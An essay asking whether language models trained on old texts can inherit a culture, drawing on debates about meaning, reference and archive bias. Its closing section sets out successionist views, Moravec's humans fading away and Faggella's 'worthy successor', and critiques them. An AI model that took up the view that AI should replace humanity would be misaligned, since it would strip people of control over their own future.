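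After participants talked to talkie, their average rating of how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a scale of one to seven. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Yakura and colleagues were studying the common belief that morals have declined, which they regard as an illusion, and talking to talkie weakened that belief. They also say that such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. The participants may have corrected an overly favorable view of the past, or they may have judged a whole population by what its writers published.

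### Who got into the archive

The difference between a population and its writers can be large. Suppose that one adult in ten writes for print, that 70 percent of these writers hold some opinion, and that 30 percent of everyone else does. In the society as a whole, the share is

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 34 percent,

but a perfect model of the printed record would put it at 70. Training on more books by the same sort of people would bring the model's figure closer to 70, not to 34. Underwood and colleagues make the same point about their own test, which they say rests disproportionately on elite experience, even though they went looking for books by women, a formerly enslaved man, and authors published in Bombay and Tokyo.

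Choices made in collecting and cleaning the texts narrow the record further. TypewriterLM's makers took 97.7 percent of its text from books in Harvard's library and kept only those that had scanned well, which probably favours good paper and clear type over cheap print. Kocur's cleaning program dropped lines in which too few of the words were alphabetic, and this removed about half of all the digits in his Polish texts. Many of these were in tables and price lists, which record daily life better than many essays do. Liu left out 825 Chinese books because he couldn't date them, which affected obscure kinds of writing most. Official histories and the Buddhist and Daoist scriptures make up much of what remains.

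A model also mixes the periods within its archive. TypewriterLM was trained on two centuries of English text, mostly from the nineteenth century, so calling it a model from 1913 can mislead. When its makers asked it to define words, it described a "wheel" as a disk turned by a locomotive, but a "coach" was still a vehicle drawn by two horses, and it related "matches" to competition rather than to lighting a fire. This mix of meanings may not match how any one person used English in 1913.

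The 1913 corpus includes some ordinary speech. Servants, shopkeepers and thieves testified at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and reporters took down much of what they said. These records make up 0.07 percent of the text.

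## Arguments on whether language models are heirs

Talkie is better than its web-trained twin at distinguishing authentic old answers from false ones, and nobody doubts that it learned this from old print. People who accept such results still disagree about whether a language model can be an heir, mostly because they disagree about what kind of thing a language model is.

### Children of the mind

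Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is the best-known case for calling machines our descendants. Moravec argued that people increasingly pass on what matters to them through culture instead of genes, and that machines would one day carry this culture forward without human help. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away", though he thought very little need be lost.

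Moravec, who built robots, expected machines to become intelligent much as animals had, by perceiving things and moving around. He pointed out that computers could already play checkers well but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and walking. His mind children would have learned about the world by living in it. Language models have had nothing like a childhood, but they learned about the world from human writing, so they have a better claim than his robots to have inherited a culture.

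Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from the results of its own actions), now defends a similar view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that digital or augmented minds will inevitably succeed us, and that people can choose to regard them as offspring. But he doubted that language models would lead to such minds, because the models imitate people instead of learning from experience. On his view, the machines would be ours because we made them, whether or not they were trained on our books.

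Being made by humans is a weak form of descent. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It had human makers, as talkie did, but it owed almost nothing to the people who had played Go for more than two thousand years. Making a machine links it to its engineers, but any link to Cicero depends on what they train it on.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) takes parenthood more literally. It proposes treating the most advanced systems with "autonomy-supporting parenting", so that they internalise values and apply them. Part of the plan is to talk with today's models as if they were subjects, even though they may not be yet, and to train later systems on the transcripts. Human pupils don't always adopt the values they are taught, so the plan needs some way to tell whether the systems have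 internalised theirs.

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) says that machines will probably become better than people at almost everything but could never be fit to lead. It argues that only biological life, which evolved in the physical world and remains part of it, can understand what is meaningful and commit itself to an ethical system. If this is right, every machine fails the commitment test, however well it does on the others. But the fact that evolution gave people the capacity to care doesn't show that nothing else could produce it. The paper also claims that AI systems will never truly understand its insights. This is hard to test, because a machine that explained those insights perfectly would still count as not understanding them.

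### Libraries and singers

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think this debate rests on a mistake. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A factory owner who buys tin doesn't need to know about strikes or new mines, because the price summarises them. A model summarises a vast body of writing in a similarly useful and imperfect way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the chatbot's answers. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making.

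On this view, the job applicant is the heir, and the model is part of what he inherits. The model would be like the cathedral library at Verona, which held Cicero's letters, while the heir was Petrarch, who read them and wrote replies to Cicero.

Shalizi called generative AI mechanised tradition in his talk, and he argues this more fully in an earlier essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). The essay uses the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in shared forms. Barzun's example is the alphabet. Millions of people who could never have invented it learn it, while Charlemagne, though intelligent, never did. Shalizi thinks models offer access to intellect in this sense.

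Shalizi also says that people ordinarily learn a tradition's formulas by immersing themselves in its products until they absorb them, and by trying to make such products themselves, ideally under someone who already knows how. This is close to a description of pretraining followed by post-training, and Shalizi agrees that large models have learned nearly all the formulas. Even experienced writers couldn't state many of these formulas. Polanyi's tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to learning writing from texts than to learning surgery from them, because much of a writer's tacit skill shows in the writing.

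Shalizi distinguishes a language model from an apprentice by what the model lacks, since he can't distinguish them by what each has learned from. He says a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even the kind of goal a thermostat has. Telling a model to be an agent, he says, only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

Barzun wrote that if someone destroyed intellect, only people with intelligence could rebuild it, which raises the question of whether machines ever add to a tradition. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives an example from Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing itself. In one match it made a move, number 37, that it estimated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Human players afterwards played better and more inventively. A library can't add to a tradition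 in this way, but al-Razi did something similar with Galen's work. However, a Go program gets a result at the end of each game, while nothing comparable corrects a model that is only predicting text.

The contrast between Go programs and language models has become less sharp since Farrell and colleagues wrote, because developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The library comparison therefore covers less of what a current model is. But the change in training doesn't refute Farrell and colleagues' claim that making the existing designs bigger would never produce agents.

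In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell compares language models to oral epic. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded Yugoslav singers who could perform many long epics. The singers rebuilt a song at each performance from a common stock of phrases and standard scenes, such as the council before a battle, though they believed they were repeating it exactly. Lord concluded that the songs had no original version. Farrell thinks a language model resembles this stock rather than a singer. A singer watches the audience, shortens the tale when people get restless, and has some reason for telling it.

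Farrell illustrates the point with a character of the novelist Gene Wolfe, a prisoner from a country where adults may speak only in memorised official phrases. The prisoner tells a story entirely in these phrases, and his listeners still wonder whether he means to praise or condemn his rulers. Farrell says we can't wonder about a model's motives in this way, since it has none. But whether models have motives is in dispute, and Farrell assumes his answer more than he argues for it. One reader also objected to his remark that models speak only when prompted, because people now set them to work online with little supervision.

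People who learn a tradition from surviving texts have an advantage over language models. Someone who learned Yugoslav epic from Lord's transcripts would start with the formulas and no audience, but she could go and find an audience.

Ted Underwood, whose team built the *Chronologic* test, is less interested in whether a model has intentions. In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, he points out that historians already find meaning in nursery rhymes, ruins and other patterns that no single author intended. People who make pictures with AI found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request gave a consistent, cartoonish style. Nobody had planned this effect, which arose because Unreal Engine is software for making video games and many captions of game screenshots on the web included its name. Underwood sees an AI model as a model of a culture, including its habits, that people can study and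 remix.

Underwood develops this in *A more interesting upside of AI*, where he quotes the complaint in the *Phaedrus* that writing can't answer questions. Writing began as an echo of speech, but it later made the index, the novel and the scientific paper possible. Underwood hopes that models of culture will also lead to new forms. People would presumably invent those forms with the models' help, as they invented the index with the help of paper.

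Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) take a related view in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*: "Models make words, but people make meaning". They draw on the critic Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on its readers and not on what its author intended. If a strong version of this were applied to a dead culture, anyone who read its books would be an heir. Valla would also have had little ground for objecting to the Donation of Constantine, since generations of lawyers had found a meaning in it that satisfied them.

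### An octopus on the cable

If a model's words mean nothing, it can hardly have inherited what its forebears said. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that a model's words mean nothing, or at least that the model can't learn what they mean.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send messages to each other by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it can only send something like praise for the invention. Later, a bear attacks A, who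 has a few sticks and urgently asks what to do with them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus in their thought experiment sees only the expressions. They argue that it could not learn what the speakers intend, however skilled it became at using those expressions.

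The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what models would be able to say. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its replies were useless as advice. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had heard only two castaways chatting, whereas a chatbot's training text includes many accounts of people meeting bears, so good advice doesn't prove that the model knows what a bear is. It does show that the arrangement of words carries far more usable information than the story suggests.

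Bender later proposed a human version, in which a person who knows no Thai is alone in the National Library of Thailand, and someone has removed every picture and every book containing another language. She asked whether that person could ever learn to understand what was left.

The decipherment of Linear B, the Bronze Age script that succeeded Linear A on Crete, comes close to testing whether patterns in a text are enough to recover its meaning. In the 1940s Alice Kober noticed that groups of words changed their endings in regular ways, and from these patterns alone she inferred that the language had inflections, as Latin does. In 1952 Michael Ventris guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns such as Knossos, which gave him some of the sounds, and the language turned out to be Greek. A tablet from Pylos then supported his reading. It had a drawing of a three-legged cauldron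 next to the word he read as "tripods", and drawings of pots with three handles, four handles and none next to the words he read as describing them. The scholars had worked out some grammar from patterns alone, but to get further they needed the names of known towns, a language they could already read, and pictures.

Bender and Koller's argument therefore barely applies to most human heirs, who can connect the words they read to things they have experienced. Petrarch's schoolmasters could explain Latin words in Italian, which he had learned around actual apples and dogs. A human reader comes close to the position of Bender and Koller's octopus, which has access only to text, when a book describes something unlike anything she has met. Averroes had no experience of theatre, and he wrote a fluent, orderly account of it that was wrong.

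### Peano and the neutrino

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that the octopus argument overlooks the history of the words. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke says something false about Peano when he repeats the claim in a text message, whereas ants that happen to crawl through the sand in the shape of the same sentence say nothing.

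Knowledge of Peano can't explain how Luke refers to him, because Luke's one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a word refers largely because of its history. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a line that leads back to Peano. In Putnam's best-known everyday example, a city-dweller who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm". The text used to train a model also has such a history, whether or not the model has access to that history.

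Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. They think that depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community, which they leave open. To make readers less sure of their intuitions, they give another case, in which someone puts Izzy in a sensory deprivation chamber at birth, with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. Izzy is the closest this literature comes to a human language model, but the case may persuade us partly because he has a human brain and an obvious reason to want to get out.

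*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that history helps fix what a word refers to, but holds that the speaker's intentions are also necessary. A person can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that his intention played no part in fixing the reference. This is a fair point, and Mandelkern and Linzen partly concede it. They allow that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as her community does, but they don't say whether models have one.

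Mandelkern and Linzen's account makes it easy for someone who knows a dead culture only from books to refer to the things its words named. The Nottingham team who tested the Old English eye salve could refer to its second plant by its Old English name, but they didn't know whether it was an onion or a leek, so they had to make two versions of the salve. MacIntyre's revivers, the standard example of people who have failed to inherit a science, could plausibly refer to neutrinos as well, since their use of the word goes back to physicists. If a model's words refer, then it has a real link to the people who wrote its training text, but the revivers have such a link to physicists and still haven't inherited physics.

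Even for human speakers, a word's history doesn't fully determine its meaning. The prophet Ezekiel saw something gleaming like *ḥashmal*, a substance nobody can now identify. An Israeli who complains that the *ḥashmal* is off means the electricity, even though her word goes back to Ezekiel's vision, because Hebrew speakers agreed on a new use. Talkie is therefore an awkward case. When it writes "wireless", it draws on text by people who meant radio, but its only readers are people today, who may think of the internet. Mandelkern and Linzen's account seems to favour radio, if talkie belongs to the older community rather than ours.

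### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether the view held by Gopnik, Shalizi and others can explain how a model's sentences mean anything. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if a loose page blew into a faulty copier by accident. Its meaning is derivative, because it depends on the meaning of the original. But a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so their meaning needs a different explanation.

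Lederman and Mahowald build an argument from simpler machines. A program that picks words at random from old books produces meaningful words but not meaningful sentences, even when the words happen to read like one. A program that takes a real sentence and swaps the names might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. They suggest that a language model preserves something broader, the intelligibility of its training text, so a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. Inherited traditions likewise depend on what the forebears did, while invented ones mostly don't. A library could also pass on meaning in this way, even though it has no mind.

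They then raise a difficulty for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state true facts about them using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is plausibly Robespierre. But nobody in the training text had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have got its reference from that text.

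A defender of the library view has to find the necessary intention in some human, perhaps the raters, the model's makers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald doubt all of these. Two teams might build identical models, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's output had meaning. A program that generates random prompts might also produce the same prompt a person wrote, and then nobody would have intended anything by it. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader can also find meaning in marks the wind has made in sand.

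It is simpler, they argue, to suppose that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a theory about the nature of minds, holds that a system has intentions, along with beliefs and desires, exactly when supposing so explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore become more confident that models have intentions. The increase may be small. Suppose that you give interpretationism a 20 percent chance of being true. If it is true, the example raises the probability that models have intentions from 50 to 80 percent, and if it is false, the probability stays at 10 percent. Your overall confidence then goes from

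0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18 percent to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 percent.

Lederman and Mahowald also say that someone would need to test how reliably models can do this.

Human heirs fall on both sides of the line between libraries and librarians. A scribe who copies Greek letters without knowing Greek passes on Plato's meaning as a photocopier would. Ben-Yehuda's circle were at least librarians, since they used old Hebrew material to refer to new things, as a Latin poet does when she needs a word for a train. The argument about Marion Starlight therefore bears on the practice test as much as on lineage, because anyone who has really acquired a language can name something new. Models appear to do this easily. Whether they do it intentionally matters more for the commitment test, because it is hard to see how anything without intentions could treat a value as binding.

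### What the human heirs brought with them

Even if a model's words refer and it can name new things, it starts with far less than any human heir had. The humanists, the revivers of Hebrew and the Heathens already had bodies, a first language and a society when they began studying the old texts, and they chose which ancestors to study. Popper's survivors kept most of this too, as part of their capacity to learn from libraries.

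Having a body matters most for the practice test, and even there only for some practices. A model trained on all of Galen can't feel for a broken bone, but it can write hexameters, argue a case or find a gap in a proof, because the products of these skills are texts.

A first language saved Petrarch from the octopus's predicament, but it also supplied much of what the revivers of Hebrew used to fill the gaps in their books. A model that begins as random numbers has no first language, such as Yiddish, to carry over. Where its books leave something out, talkie can draw only on other English from before 1931 (apart from leaks and its modern post-training), so its content may drift less than that of a person who grew up with television. In this respect it is more like Itamar Ben-Yehuda, who learned Hebrew as his first language, than like his father. The English of the web is something like a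 first language for a general chatbot, and Astra may have picked up its misplaced "thee" and "thou" from modern imitations of old prose.

Most models get more of the correction and recognition that a society provides than one might expect. They learn largely from recent writing, much of it by living people, and Farrell and colleagues mention tens of thousands of workers who rate models' answers. The humanists had no Romans to tell them when they used a word wrongly. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that the raters' feedback is what ties a model's words to the world, because it holds the model to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without such feedback also seem to produce meaningful text. Either way, today's raters can correct a chatbot's modern English, but they know no better than the humanists did how Cicero sounded.

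Living writers can also refuse to recognize language models as their heirs. Cicero had no say in whether Petrarch called himself his successor, but many novelists have sued AI companies for training models on their books without permission. If anything, these novelists assume that the models learned a good deal from their books. But recognition is one of the links that can satisfy the lineage test, and some of the models' forebears are alive and can withhold it.

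People can inherit from ancestors they didn't choose, as Israeli children inherited Hebrew. But a child can later reject what she was brought up with, and it is unclear whether a model can do anything comparable. A model also learns from conflicting sources at once. Its training text includes Cicero's attacks on Mark Antony, defences of Antony, and sermons against both men, and nobody could feel bound by all of these. In post-training, developers decide which values the finished chatbot will express, whereas Petrarch and Vergerio, who disagreed about which Cicero to follow, made that choice for themselves.

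The body and the society also matter for commitment because they give a person something to lose. Boscoli lost his life because he admired Brutus. GPT-4 could write "no rush" in its letter for Nosoponus because no one was waiting for the books, as Katznelson's experiment brings out. Until we know what a model could lose by keeping to a rule, we can't easily say what it would mean for a model to keep one despite a loss. A developer might train a model to keep its word even when breaking it would earn a higher rating, but we still wouldn't know whether the model had anything to lose.

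### Heirs and successors

Moravec conflated two claims, that machines may inherit human culture and that it would be acceptable for them to replace us. Calling the machines our children makes the second claim seem to follow from the first, since most parents hope their children will outlive them. But parents will die anyway, and they don't usually want their children to cause their deaths or want everyone else's family to disappear.

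Inheriting a culture also doesn't require displacing its previous owners. A house can go to one heir and not another, but readers in Constantinople still had Aristotle's works after readers in Baghdad acquired them. Even if the Byzantines had neglected those works, as some Muslims in Baghdad claimed, that would not have given the Abbasids a right to Byzantine territory.

Property law distinguishes being an heir from being entitled to the inheritance. In 1882, a sixteen-year-old boy in New York State poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and was thinking of changing his will. The will was valid and named the boy as heir, but in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) the state's highest court refused to let him have the property, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

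Moravec imagined a gentler outcome, in which people fade away without violence. Whether this would be acceptable depends partly on whether people agreed to it and partly on what was left. A machine could retain all of human literature, add to it and get every date right, but if it had no experiences, nobody would be left to enjoy any of it. None of the four tests can show whether a machine has experiences.

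Some present-day successionists don't rely on inheritance. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer that it, rather than humanity, shape the future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Faggella opposes human torment and destruction, but objects that his position still allows a digital species to replace humanity as we know it. The paper counts even this as a danger, because people would be giving up the power to set their own goals. Neither Faggella's argument nor this objection depends on how well the successor knows inherited texts such as Cicero's.
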